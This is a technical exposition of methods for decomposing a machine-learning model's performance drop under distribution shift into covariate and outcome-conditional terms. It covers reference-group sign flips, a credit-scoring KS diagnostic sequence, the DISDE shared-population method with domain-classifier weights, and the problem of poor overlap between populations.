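Economists have known since 1973 that the numbers in a decomposition depend on the reference group. To find out whether the conclusions also depend on it, Quintero and colleagues decomposed the difference between men's and women's rates of death in hospital, using records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The covariates were age, type of unit and four measurements at admission: heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. Choosing a reference group raises the same problem here as it does when the outcome is a model's error.

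They made 139 subsets of the data and fitted five kinds of model to each subset, separately for men and women. One of the five, TabPFN, is a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tabular data. They counted a sign flip whenever the covariate term or the outcome term was positive with one sex as the reference and negative with the other.

| Model | Subsets with a sign flip (of 139) | Significant at the 5% level |
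|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

The counts in the right-hand column make the problem look worse than it is. Quintero and colleagues called a flip significant if at least one of the two estimates differed reliably from zero, so the other could be indistinguishable from zero. The subsets also aren't separate tests, because a hundred of them are random samples of half or 30% of the same patients, and the rest are groups such as a range of ages or heart rates. The counts do show that using a flexible model doesn't remove the problem, but not why flips were more common with flexible models. Such models can represent more ways in which men and women differ, but they can also fit more noise, and a 30% sample has only about 1,000 patients.

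The covariate term changes sign among the 816 patients whose heart rate on admission was between the 50th and 75th percentiles. In this subset, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's. In the linear decomposition with women as the reference, the covariate term is +2.1 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and a doctor might conclude that the men arrived in worse condition. With men as the reference, the term is −0.7 points, with a standard error of 1.1, which suggests that the men's condition on arrival made little difference or even favored them slightly.

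Much of the disagreement comes from the coefficient for age. The men were 3.9 years older on average. In the women's regression, each year of age adds about 0.39 points to the risk of death, so age alone accounts for about 1.5 of the 2.1 points. In the men's regression, the coefficient for age is almost zero. Age very likely affects whether men survive intensive care, so this result may partly reflect poor fit or chance. The other models give mixed evidence on this. Logistic regression shows the same reversal as linear regression. The neural network, XGBoost and TabPFN give a positive covariate term with either reference, though with women as the reference it is too small to distinguish from zero.

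However, poor fit and small samples can't be the whole explanation. Quintero and colleagues show this with a simulated example in which they know the true relationships. Group H has an average body mass index (BMI) of 25, and its average blood pressure is 110.4 + 1.0 × BMI. Group K has an average BMI of 27, and its average blood pressure is 100 + 1.4 × BMI. Group H's average blood pressure is 2.4 units lower than group K's. The outcome term is −0.4 with H as the reference and +0.4 with K, and more data or a better model would not change this reversal. The sign changes because the two lines cross at a BMI of 26, so group H has the lower blood pressure at K's average BMI but the higher at its own.

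They also prove that such cases are common across the possible coefficient values. They rescale each covariate so that its average is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, which makes the covariate term equal to the sum of the reference group's coefficients. If every coefficient in both groups is equally likely to take any value between −M and M, each sum is as likely to be negative as positive. The two sums therefore have opposite signs in exactly half of all cases, for any M and any number of covariates. For the outcome term, the proportion of sign disagreements passes 40% with a modest number of covariates and approaches half as more are added.

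The theorem doesn't predict how often reversals happen in real data, because it assumes the two groups' coefficients are unrelated. In practice, a factor that raises men's risk of death usually raises women's too. With linear regression, the covariate term reversed in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets.

Quintero and colleagues then searched for reversals in 2016 census survey records of 871,849 full-time workers. Within single states and industries, they compared Black with white workers, men with women, and native-born with foreign-born workers. With linear regression, a sign flipped in 35 of 217 comparisons of log income, and 11 of those flips were significant at the 5% level. For health insurance, a sign flipped in 60 of 183 comparisons, and 33 of those flips were significant. Boosted trees produced 29 flips for income, slightly fewer than linear regression, so the pattern in the hospital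 data doesn't always hold.

They advise reporting both references every time, which takes little extra work when outcomes are available from both populations. In the example with young and old people, this would give a range of 8 to 12 points for the covariate term and 7 to 11 for the outcome term. Both changes clearly made the model worse, but the ranges don't show that either one was the main cause.

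### A fixed sequence in credit-risk monitoring

Some organizations instead set one order in their procedures. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes such an order for banks whose credit-scoring models have become worse at separating borrowers who default from borrowers who repay. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures this separation. It is the largest difference, over all cutoff scores, between the percentage of defaulters who score below the cutoff and the percentage of repaying borrowers who do.

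The sequence has four steps:

1. Resample the data to check that the fall in KS exceeds the bank's threshold by more than chance could explain. Wang's simulations use a threshold of 20%.
2. Remove products that exist in only one of the two periods, and reweight the earlier period to the current mix of products.
3. Reweight the earlier period again, using a domain classifier, so that its borrowers' covariates match those of current borrowers.
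4. Treat any remaining fall as evidence that the model itself has degraded, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding it.

After steps 2 and 3, the bank stops if the remaining fall is within the threshold. In one of Wang's simulations, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of borrowers and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the earlier period gave a KS of 20.7%, so covariate shift accounted for the fall. In another simulation, the covariates kept the same distribution but the model became worse at separating borrowers. KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but reweighting gave 75.4%, so the analysis continued to step 4.

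Each of these simulations has one cause, so the order hardly matters. It matters when both changes happen together, because the sequence replaces the covariates first and leaves any interaction in the remainder. Suppose a bank applied this sequence to the earlier example, in which the error rate fell to 5% among the young and rose to 45% among the old. Reweighting the source to the target's ages gives an error rate of 22%. The actual target rate of 29% is 32% higher, so with a 20% threshold the bank would conclude that the model had degraded. If the bank had replaced the error rates first and kept the source's ages, it would have seen total error fall from 14% to 13%.

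Wang's order still makes sense for a bank, which needs to know how well the model works for its current customers. But "degradation" is a misleading name for the remainder, because the scoring formula hasn't changed and the remainder depends partly on which borrowers have become more common. Wang's order also puts products ahead of other covariates, so if a new mix of products brings in younger borrowers, the effect of their age counts as a change in business. For such changes, Wang suggests measures such as different cutoffs for particular products.

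The stopping rule can also miss a real change. Wang simulated a bank that added and discontinued products and had a different mix of the remaining ones, and also made the model worse at separating borrowers within each continuing product. KS fell by 16.5%, and only 7.1 percentage points of that remained after the adjustment for products. The inquiry would stop at step 1 with a 20% threshold and could stop after step 2 with a 10% threshold, leaving the weaker separation within products unexamined.

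## Reweighting both populations to a shared one

Replacing the covariates first requires the model's error rate under the old relationship for every kind of person in the target, including kinds that are rare in the source. Replacing the outcomes first requires its error rate under the new relationship for every kind of person in the source, including kinds that are rare in the target. In both cases, a few unusual people may determine much of the estimate. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition"), instead compares the two relationships only where both populations have a reasonable number of cases.

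The comparison takes place on a shared population, S, which the analyst constructs. The frequency of covariates x in S is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where ∝ means "proportional to", so the analyst rescales the results to add up to 1. If either population lacks a certain kind of case, the product is zero and S lacks it too. If a kind of case is much rarer in one population than in the other, the formula gives roughly the smaller of the two frequencies. A case is therefore common in S only if it is common in both source and target. Other formulas share this property, and in the census experiments Cai and colleagues got similar results from most of them.

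### The three terms

DISDE goes from the source loss to the target loss in three steps instead of two:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The outcome term, in the middle, keeps the mix of cases fixed at S and changes the relationship between features and outcomes from the source's to the target's. If this term is large, it may help to look for a feature missing from the records or to collect new outcomes from the target.

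The other two brackets divide the covariate term. The source-to-shared term, E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], is positive if S has more of the cases that the model already did badly on in the source. The source contains plenty of these cases, so refitting the model with more weight on them may be enough. The shared-to-target term, E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], is positive if the model does badly on cases that are common in the target but rare or absent in the source. That suggests collecting data on those cases.

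In the example with young and old people, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 for the young and 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15 for the old. After rescaling, S is 64% young and 36% old. The four averages are:

| Mix of ages | Error rates | Young | Old | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 80% | 20% | 14.0% |
| Shared | Source | 64% | 36% | 17.2% |
| Shared | Target | 64% | 36% | 25.8% |
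| Target | Target | 40% | 60% | 33.0% |

The source-to-shared term is 3.2 points, the outcome term is 8.6 and the shared-to-target term is 7.2. The change in ages therefore accounts for 10.4 of the 19 points. The outcome term is between the 7 and 11 points from the two orders of replacement because the age mix in S is between those of the source and the target.

DISDE splits the 4 points of interaction between two terms rather than removing them. It puts 1.6 in the outcome term, because S has more old people than the source and their error rate rose more. The other 2.4 are in the shared-to-target term, which counts the remaining increase in old people at the target's higher error rates. This split is still a convention, but it is less arbitrary than choosing an order because it treats source and target alike.

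With only two groups, the mix in S always lies between the source and target mixes, but with more groups it may not. Suppose the source is 70% young, 20% middle-aged and 10% old, and the target is 10% young, 20% middle-aged and 70% old. The error rate is 10% for everyone in the source. In the target it is 20% for the middle-aged and still 10% for everyone else. Both orders of replacement give an outcome term of 2 points and a covariate term of zero. But S is 36% middle-aged, so DISDE gives an outcome term of 3.6 points and a shared-to-target term of −1.6. The 3.6 is correct for the shared population, but the new relationship added only 2 points to the target's error rate, so DISDE's outcome term isn't a reliable measure of its effect in the target.

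### Weights from a domain classifier

Nobody can draw a sample from S, because it doesn't exist. An analyst can, however, weight the source cases to resemble S, which gives E_S[R_P], and weight the target cases to resemble S, which gives E_S[R_Q]. Dividing s(x) by p(x) and by q(x) gives the weights:

s(x)/p(x) ∝ q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) for source cases,

s(x)/q(x) ∝ p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)) for target cases.

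If the two samples are equally large, a domain classifier estimates q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), the probability that a case with covariates x comes from the target. Each source case therefore gets a weight equal to its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target case gets its estimated probability of coming from the source, so the cases that look most like the other population count most.

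In the example, a young person has a 1/3 probability of coming from the target and an old person 3/4. Weighting the source by these probabilities gives 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.267 for the young and 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15 for the old. Weighting the target by the probabilities of coming from the source, 2/3 and 1/4, gives 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.267 and 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. Both weighted samples are therefore 64% young and 36% old.

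These weights can't become extreme. To make the source resemble the target itself, the analyst would need weights of π/(1 − π), where π is the probability of coming from the target. A source case with π = 0.99 would then count 99 times as much as one with π = 0.5, compared with about twice as much under DISDE.

Samples are rarely the same size, and the classifier's probabilities depend on their sizes. Suppose the analyst has nine source cases for every target case. The classifier would then give a young person a 5% chance of coming from the target and an old person a 25% chance. Using these figures directly as weights would produce a population that is 46% young, and the outcome term would be 10.4 points instead of 8.6, only because the analyst had fewer target cases. The correction uses α, the share of the pooled cases that come from the target. By Bayes' rule,

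π(x) = αq(x) / (αq(x) + (1 − α)p(x)).

Dividing π(x) by α and 1 − π(x) by 1 − α therefore gives quantities proportional to q(x) and p(x). Putting those into the earlier weights and dropping constants gives

w_P(x) = π(x) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))] for source cases,

w_Q(x) = (1 − π(x)) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))] for target cases.

With α = 0.1, a young person in the source gets a weight of 0.37 and an old person gets 0.83. The ratio of these weights is the same as the ratio of 1/3 to 3/4, so S is again 64% young.

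The whole procedure is:

1. Compute the model's average loss on source cases that it was not trained on, which estimates E_P[R_P], and its average loss on the target cases, which estimates E_Q[R_Q].
2. Pool the two samples and calculate α.
3. Train a domain classifier on the covariates alone, and get π(x) for each case from a version of the classifier that did not train on that case.
4. Calculate w_P for the source cases and w_Q for the target cases.
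5. Add up the weighted losses of the source cases and divide by the sum of their weights, which estimates E_S[R_P]. Do the same for the target cases to estimate E_S[R_Q].
6. Subtract each of the four averages from the next to get the three terms.
7. Repeat the calculation on resampled data to get standard errors.

The procedure needs outcomes from both populations. It works for any performance measure that averages over individual cases, such as the error rate. Cai and colleagues note that it does not apply directly to the F1 score, which combines two error rates, or to the loss of the worst-off subgroup. The KS statistic that banks use to monitor credit scores isn't an average over borrowers either.

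### Samples with too many young people

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on their two deliberately skewed census samples, one with nobody over 25 and one that overrepresented people 25 and under, using the general population as the target for both. The samples differed from the target only in age, which was one of the covariates, so employment had the same relationship to the covariates in source and target. A correct decomposition should therefore give an outcome term of zero.

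The table gives the points of accuracy that each term accounts for, with standard errors in brackets:

| Term | Nobody over 25 | Too many up to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Source to shared | 0.2 (0.4) | 2.0 (0.8) |
| Outcome | 0.0 (0.4) | 0.3 (1.0) |
| Shared to target | 17.2 (0.3) | 5.2 (0.6) |
| Whole drop | 17.4 | 7.5 |

DISDE gave an outcome term close to zero in both tests. When the training sample had nobody over 25, almost all of the drop was in the shared-to-target term, and the domain classifier relied most on age. Both findings suggested collecting data on older people, which worked. When the training sample instead had too many people aged 25 or under, the source-to-shared term was larger. Cai and colleagues inferred that reweighting the existing records might be enough, and reweighting did improve the model.

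The choice of remedy was less clear from the numbers than this suggests. In the second test, reweighting worked even though the shared-to-target term still made up about 70% of the drop. That term doesn't distinguish cases that are rare in the source from cases that are missing, and reweighting can help only with the rare ones. Cai and colleagues could also compare two decompositions, whereas an analyst with a failing model usually has one. Counting the people over 25 in the source would have been a more direct way to choose the remedy.

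To find out whether a better model is possible, Cai and colleagues decompose regret, the model's loss minus the loss of the best model for the same population. In their example, the source is everyone up to 25, the target is everyone 18 and over, and S consists mostly of people aged 18 to 25. Their model, trained on people of all ages, is less accurate on S than on either population. Employment is easy to predict for people under 18, because few of them have jobs, but harder to predict for people aged 18 to 25, because some are still in school and others are not.

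Accuracy rises again from S to the target, but regret rises too. Older adults are easier to predict, and the model gains less accuracy from this than a model fitted to the target does. A decomposition of accuracy would not show this shortfall. The size of the regret depends on how good the comparison models are, though. Cai and colleagues used random forests, which average many decision trees, and allowed the trees up to six successive splits in the comparison models but only two in the model under study. Some of the regret may come from that difference.

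### Aligned features in satellite images

An image has so many pixels that it isn't useful to compare how often each combination of pixel values occurs in the two populations. Cai and colleagues therefore replaced X with φ(X), the features a neural network computes in its last layer before the prediction. They used this version to find out why a popular remedy for distribution shift had failed.

The task was to classify land use in satellite images from the FMoW-wilds dataset. The source images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 onward, and the two sets also contain different proportions of images from each region of the world. One group of networks used ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the source. The other group used DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), which trains on labeled source images and unlabeled target images. Its goal is to learn features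 that predict land use in the source but make it hard to tell which set an image comes from. If it succeeds, the covariate shift in the features should mostly disappear.

The drops in accuracy, again in points with standard errors in brackets, were:

| Term | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Source to shared | 2.8 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.1) |
| Outcome, given the features | 0.0 (0.4) | 5.3 (0.4) |
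| Shared to target | 4.6 (0.2) | 1.5 (0.1) |
| Whole drop | 7.4 | 7.0 |

As intended, DANN reduced the two covariate terms from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the outcome term rose from zero to 5.3, so the total drop hardly changed, and DANN was no more accurate on the target images than ordinary training.

The share of farmland in a set of images equals the chance of farmland given the features, averaged over the features. Suppose farmland becomes more common in the target. If a method forces the features to have the same distribution in both sets, only a change in the chance of farmland given the features can account for the increase. Cai and colleagues conclude more generally that assuming the features should look the same in both populations may be inappropriate, and that methods which guard only against covariate shift can replace it with outcome-conditional shift.

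The outcome term here concerns the relationship between land use and the features DANN learned. In an extreme case, a network could compute the same features for every image. There would then be no covariate shift, and the whole drop would go into the outcome term, even if every image had the same label it would have had in the source. So the 5.3 points show that DANN's features relate to land use differently in the target, though the relationship between the images themselves and land use may not have changed.

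The figures are averages over three networks of each kind, which Cai and colleagues downloaded already trained. The standard errors come from resampling images with the networks held fixed, so they omit the variation from retraining. The journal version reports the decomposition for a single DANN network.

### How a poor domain classifier distorts the terms

An inaccurate domain classifier produces inaccurate weights. Suppose the classifier in the example with young and old people is overconfident. It gives a young person a 20% chance of coming from the target instead of 33%, and an old person 90% instead of 75%. The weighted source sample is then 47% young, while the weighted target sample is 84% young. Because the two samples don't represent the same population, the difference between their losses is no longer due to the relationship alone. The three terms become 6.6, −0.9 and 13.3 points.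 An analyst would conclude from the outcome term of −0.9 that the relationship had barely changed, when that term should be 8.6.

A classifier that learns too little has the opposite effect. If it gives everyone a 50% chance, all the weights are equal and each weighted sample is the same as the original. Both covariate terms are then zero, and the outcome term is the full 19 points. Any covariate shift that the classifier fails to detect is counted in the outcome term, so a finding that outcome-conditional shift dominates could be the result of a weak classifier.

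The classifier that gives everyone a 50% chance of coming from the target is also perfectly calibrated, because half of them do. Good calibration is therefore not enough. Cai and colleagues recommend the usual checks on propensity scores, which cover calibration, overlap and balance. Balance means that the covariates have the same distribution in the two weighted samples, and checking it would reveal the flaws in both classifiers. Cai and colleagues also suggest confirming that the average predicted probability equals the share of cases from the target. This catches gross errors but is easy to pass. The overconfident classifier averages 48%, close to the correct 50%.

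A classifier is likely to be overconfident when scored on its own training cases. A random forest partly memorizes them and gives them probabilities close to 0 or 1. Cai and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the data into parts, train the classifier on all but one part, apply it to the part left out, and repeat until every case has a probability from a classifier that was not trained on it. In the census tests, they trained the employment model on 80% of the source sample and used the other 20% and the whole target sample for the decomposition. They cross-fitted the domain classifier in three parts.

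Reusing the same target sample after changing the model, for example by adding a feature that the decomposition suggested, is also risky. The new model may look better than it is because the analyst used that sample to choose it. Cai and colleagues expect this effect to be negligible in most reasonable uses. That seems fair for one or two changes, but less so if the analyst tries dozens of features.

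### Sampling error

Weighting makes a sample less informative because some cases get very little weight. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight. In the example, weighting 1,000 cases from each population to resemble S gives an effective sample size of about 860 for the source and 810 for the target. Weighting the source cases to resemble the target, as the covariates-first order requires, reduces their effective sample size to 500. The larger effective sample is the main statistical advantage of using the shared population. This advantage shrinks as the two populations differ more, because only a few cases from each have much weight.

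Standard errors also have to account for the error in estimating the weights. Cai and colleagues proved that the estimates of E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q] are approximately normal around their true values in large samples, with standard errors that halve when the sample quadruples. This holds even if the classifier needs up to sixteen times the data to halve its error. They also argue, less formally, that without further assumptions no other estimator could have a smaller variance in large samples.

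The theorem requires the covariates to lie in a bounded region and have a density that is nowhere close to zero. The true probability π(x) must stay away from 0 and 1 and vary smoothly with x. Losses must not be too extreme, which is always true of an error rate. The classifier must be a kernel smoother, which estimates π(x) by the share of target cases among the cases near x, and it must use a smaller neighborhood than would be best for predicting which population a case comes from.

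This last condition, called undersmoothing, is needed because averaging over thousands of cases removes noise but not systematic error. A small neighborhood gives noisy estimates that are right on average, while a larger one gives steadier estimates with a systematic error. Cai and colleagues advise choosing settings that undersmooth mildly, but concede that no reliable automatic way to do so is well known.

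Cai and colleagues' experiments don't meet all of these conditions. They used random forests and logistic regression as domain classifiers, and many of the census covariates are yes-or-no categories. When the training sample had nobody over 25, π(x) was exactly 1 for everyone older. That violation is probably harmless, since S gives no weight to people with π(x) = 1. They note that similar results exist for other estimators, but those results need their own conditions, and it is hard to verify whether a particular random forest meets them.

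In practice they obtain standard errors by resampling. The theorem justifies the half-sample bootstrap, which repeatedly draws half of the data without replacement and recomputes the terms. They conjecture that the ordinary bootstrap, which draws a full-sized sample with replacement, also works, and they recommend it because it is simpler. The two gave similar standard errors in the census tests, while a third method, based on the formula in the theorem, usually gave larger ones. When people up to 25 were overrepresented, the source-to-shared term was 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8 from resampling but 1.1 from the formula. A 95% confidence interval for this term, which was the one that suggested reweighting, excludes zero only with the resampling standard errors.

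### Later estimators

In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) object to how nearly all earlier decompositions were estimated. Those methods put a machine-learning estimate, such as a set of classifier weights, into a formula as if it were the true value. Such estimates usually approach the true value too slowly for ordinary confidence intervals around the result to be valid. The theorem about DISDE is consistent with this objection because undersmoothing can avoid the problem. But people normally tune classifiers to predict well, which is different from undersmoothing them.

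Feng and colleagues use debiased estimators instead. These combine two models, one for the weights and one for the conditional loss, and use each to correct the other. For the covariates-first order, which they follow, an estimator of this kind has the form

E_Q[R_P] ≈ average over target cases of r(x) + average over source cases of w(x) × (loss − r(x)),

where r(x) is a model's estimate of R_P(x) and w(x) estimates q(x)/p(x). In the example with young and old people, suppose r is right for the young, at 10%, but gives 20% for the old when the truth is 30%. The first average is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16%. The old people in the source have losses 10 points higher than r predicts, so the second average is 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6 points. The sum is 22%, which is correct. If r had been right and the weights wrong, the second average would have been zero and the answer would still have been 22%.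 When both are slightly wrong, the error is roughly the product of the two errors, and so is usually small. Feng and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples, but the intervals are for the covariates-first terms (8 and 11 points in the example), not for DISDE's.

A confidence interval can be unreliable when one of the two models is wrong, even if the estimate has little bias. Tigre and Souto, who adapt DISDE to the errors of simulated consumer panels, use a similar two-model estimator to correct for survey nonresponse. In simulations where the model for the weights was wrong and the model for the answers was right, the estimates had little bias, but their 95% confidence intervals contained the truth only 88% to 94% of the time.

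*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) measures the shifts themselves instead of their effect on a model's loss. It uses optimal transport, which measures how far the cases in one population would have to move to match the other. The paper corrects the usual estimates of this distance, which are too high when there are many covariates, and uses the results to bound a model's performance.

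Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, stays closer to DISDE. Oda trains two domain classifiers, one that sees only X and one that sees both X and Y. If knowing the outcome makes it easier to tell which population a case comes from, the relationship between X and Y must have changed. The measure is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses on new cases:

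D = log loss given X − log loss given X and Y.

With perfect classifiers, D is zero when only the covariates have changed, no matter how much. If the covariates haven't changed and they fully determine the outcome, D/ln 2 is the share of cases whose outcome is now different. Oda tested ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, some with a change in the covariates and others with a change in the relationship between covariates and outcome. D separated the two kinds of pair perfectly, as did a method that compares each case with its nearest neighbors. In a further test, the nearest-neighbor method began to fail at 64 covariates, while D still worked at 256 after Oda replaced the random forests with boosted trees.

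D, like DISDE, shows a change in the relationship where there is none if the classifier that uses only X is poor. Oda proves that D can exceed its true value by at most that classifier's excess loss, and can fall short by at most the excess loss of the classifier that also uses Y. To rule out a false alarm, an analyst therefore has to worry only about the classifier that uses only X. One of Oda's classifiers went wrong because the boosted trees in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, stop training early by default when there are more than 10,000 cases, which erased the signal from Y.

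D can't replace the outcome term, because it isn't in units of the model's loss. It is more useful as a check when DISDE gives a large outcome term and the analyst distrusts the classifier. Like DISDE, D is less informative when the two populations are easy to tell apart. Its largest possible value falls as the covariates alone better reveal which population a case comes from, so a value near zero is then not evidence that the relationship stayed the same. Cai and colleagues have released Python code for DISDE, and Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark applies the method to many pairs of populations, include it in their WhyShift package.

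## Populations that barely overlap

DISDE's shared population must exclude cases found only in the source or only in the target, because there is no definite answer to whether the outcome relationship changed for them. For example, suppose a model trained at a children's hospital does badly on 70-year-olds at another hospital. An analyst can't compare how symptoms relate to disease at that age in the two hospitals, because the children's hospital has no 70-year-old patients.

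### Why the missing relationship can take any value

Chen and Xia, in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove this as a lemma. Let P_X and Q_X be the distributions of the covariates in the source and the target, and let A be an event such as "the patient has the disease". Probability theory defines the source's conditional probability P(A | X = x) only through totals. For every set B of covariate values, it must satisfy

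P(A and X in B) = ∫_B P(A | X = x) dP_X(x).

Now take a region N that has zero probability in the source, such as patients over 18. The values of P(A | X = x) inside N add nothing to the integral, so an analyst can replace them all with any constant c between 0 and 1 and the equation still holds. The average over the target then becomes

E_Q[P(A | X)] = (the part from outside N) + c × Q_X(N).

If some target cases lie in N, this average depends on c, which no amount of source data can determine. The average is therefore arbitrary in the lemma's sense. The same argument applies to the conditional loss, and so to E_Q[R_P].

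Because c lies between 0 and 1, arbitrary values of c in N can change the average by at most the share of the target that lies in N. If that share is 1%, the error rate under the source's relationship is uncertain by one percentage point, compared with 50 points if the share is half.

*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that several fields exclude the problem by assumption. Causal inference, for example, assumes "positivity", meaning that every kind of person could have ended up in either group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that without this assumption, even thinking about the counterfactual outcomes raises philosophical difficulties. Sometimes, though, the gap is only in the sample. If a survey missed older people who do live in the source state, interviewing them would fill the gap.

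### Where the three terms put these cases

Suppose a model trained on people under 65 is applied to a population in which half the people are older:

| Group | Share of source | Share of target | Error rate in source | Error rate in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 50% | undefined | 40% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 10% | 26% |

The shared population contains only people under 65, so DISDE gives a source-to-shared term of 0, an outcome term of 2 points and a shared-to-target term of 14. An analyst would conclude that covariate shift caused most of the 16-point drop. But the 14 points come from the target's error rate among older people, and nothing in the data shows whether that rate reflects a changed relationship. The covariates-first split depends entirely on what the analyst assumes about them:

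| Assumed error rate for older people under the source's relationship | Covariate term | Outcome term |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | 1 |
| 38% | 14 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 16 |

The middle row matches DISDE's figures. It is based on the assumption that the new relationship added 2 points to the error rate among older people, as it did among younger ones. Anyone who reads DISDE's outcome term as the effect on the whole target makes the same assumption. It may be reasonable, but the source has no data on older people.

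Whether the drop is labeled covariate shift or outcome-conditional shift often doesn't matter for repairing the model, because collecting outcomes for older people in the target would help under all three assumptions. The label matters if the analyst plans to use data on older people from a third population, which will help only if the relationship between covariates and outcome there resembles the target's. It also matters when counting how often outcome-conditional shift is the main cause of a drop, because DISDE will classify some changes in that relationship as covariate shift.

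The same thing happens when cases are merely rare in the source. Suppose 1% of the source is 65 or over and has an error rate of 10%, like everyone else there. The change in ages alone would then not have raised the error rate, so the covariates-first order assigns all 16 points to the outcome term. But the shared population is only 3% older people, so DISDE assigns 2.8 points to the outcome term and 13.2 to the shared-to-target term. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary to measure part of the covariate shift under the source's relationship and the rest under the target's. When overlap is poor, that choice can determine how the points are divided between the terms.

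Economists met this problem when comparing men's and women's wages, since some men have combinations of education and experience that no woman in the data has. *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps* (Ñopo, 2008) divides the wage gap into four parts. Two are the usual explained and unexplained parts, calculated only for men and women with comparable characteristics. The third covers men without a female counterpart, and the fourth covers women without a male counterpart. In the example, this method would give the same 14 points but attribute them to people without a counterpart, which is a more accurate name than covariate shift.

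### Three formulas for the shared population

The analyst also has to decide how common a case must be in both populations to count as shared. Cai and colleagues consider three formulas:

- product: s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))
- minimum: s(x) ∝ the smaller of p(x) and q(x)
- cut-off: s(x) ∝ p(x) + q(x) if the smaller frequency is at least ε times the larger, and 0 otherwise.

In the example with young and old people, the three formulas divide the 19-point drop as follows:

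| Formula | Young people in S | Source to shared | Outcome | Shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 64% | 3.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Minimum | 67% | 2.7 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Cut-off, ε = 0.3 | 60% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Cut-off, ε = 0.4 | 100% | −4.0 | 5.0 | 18.0 |

The product and the minimum give similar answers because p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) is always between half the smaller frequency and the whole of it. The cut-off behaves differently because a small change in ε can remove a whole group. Old people are a third as common in the source as in the target, so they count fully at ε = 0.3 and not at all at ε = 0.4. The advantage of the cut-off is that an analyst can say exactly who is in the comparison.

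When Cai and colleagues repeated their three census experiments with each formula, only the cut-off stood out. Its results varied with ε, and they recommend against it. But these experiments are a fairly easy test of the outcome term, because in two of the three only the age mix differed between source and target, so the true outcome term is zero for any shared population. Only the West Virginia and Maryland comparison, with education left out, could show how the choice of formula affects a nonzero outcome term.

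### Why many covariates leave little overlap

Two populations can look similar on every covariate and still have few comparable cases. Suppose the covariates are independent yes-or-no variables, each true for 50% of the source and 60% of the target. With equal samples from both, the best possible domain classifier identifies the correct population 55% of the time from one covariate, about 84% from a hundred, and 99% from five hundred. With that many covariates, nearly every person has a combination of values that is much more likely in one population than in the other.

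D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analyze overlap between treated and untreated patients, and the same mathematics applies to source and target populations. If every case has a probability between η and 1 − η of coming from the target, no domain classifier can be right more than 1 − η of the time. The total information that distinguishes the populations therefore has an upper limit that depends on η but not on the number of covariates. Adding a covariate never reduces this information, so if overlap holds with many covariates, the average covariate can add almost nothing.

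They also bound how much data remains after an analyst discards the cases outside the overlap:

share of cases with probability between η and 1 − η ≤ (1 − accuracy of the best classifier) / η.

If the best classifier is 99% accurate, at most 10% of cases have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. DISDE gives the other cases so little weight that its outcome term describes a small and perhaps unusual part of each population.

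A long list of covariates doesn't always destroy overlap. If only a few of them differ between the populations, or if they all reflect a few underlying traits, extra covariates provide little information about which population a case comes from. Sometimes an analyst can also remove the covariates that cause the problem. A telephone area code, for example, would identify West Virginians almost perfectly but probably add little information about whether they have jobs. D'Amour and colleagues suggest dropping such covariates from the analysis instead of dropping people.

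It is hard to know which covariates are safe to remove. If education is removed from the census records, more West Virginians and Marylanders have identical covariates, but the relationship between those covariates and employment then differs between the states. With more covariates, two people with the same record are more likely to be comparable, but such pairs are rarer.

### Comparing outcomes at nearby points

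Chen and Xia get around the gap by comparing outcomes at nearby covariate values instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport to pair source cases with target cases, choosing the pairing that minimizes

average distance between x_P and x_Q + β × (a penalty for departing from random pairing),

where x_P and x_Q are the covariates of the paired cases and β is a small positive number. The minimum, Δ_X, is their measure of covariate shift. The penalty spreads each case over several partners and guarantees that exactly one pairing is best. Their measure of outcome-conditional shift is

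Δ_Y = average over the pairs of W(source outcomes at x_P, target outcomes at x_Q),

where W is the transport distance between two distributions of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome coded 0 and 1, W is the difference between the two probabilities. Since x_P always occurs in the source and x_Q in the target, Δ_Y has a definite value even when the populations have no covariate values in common.

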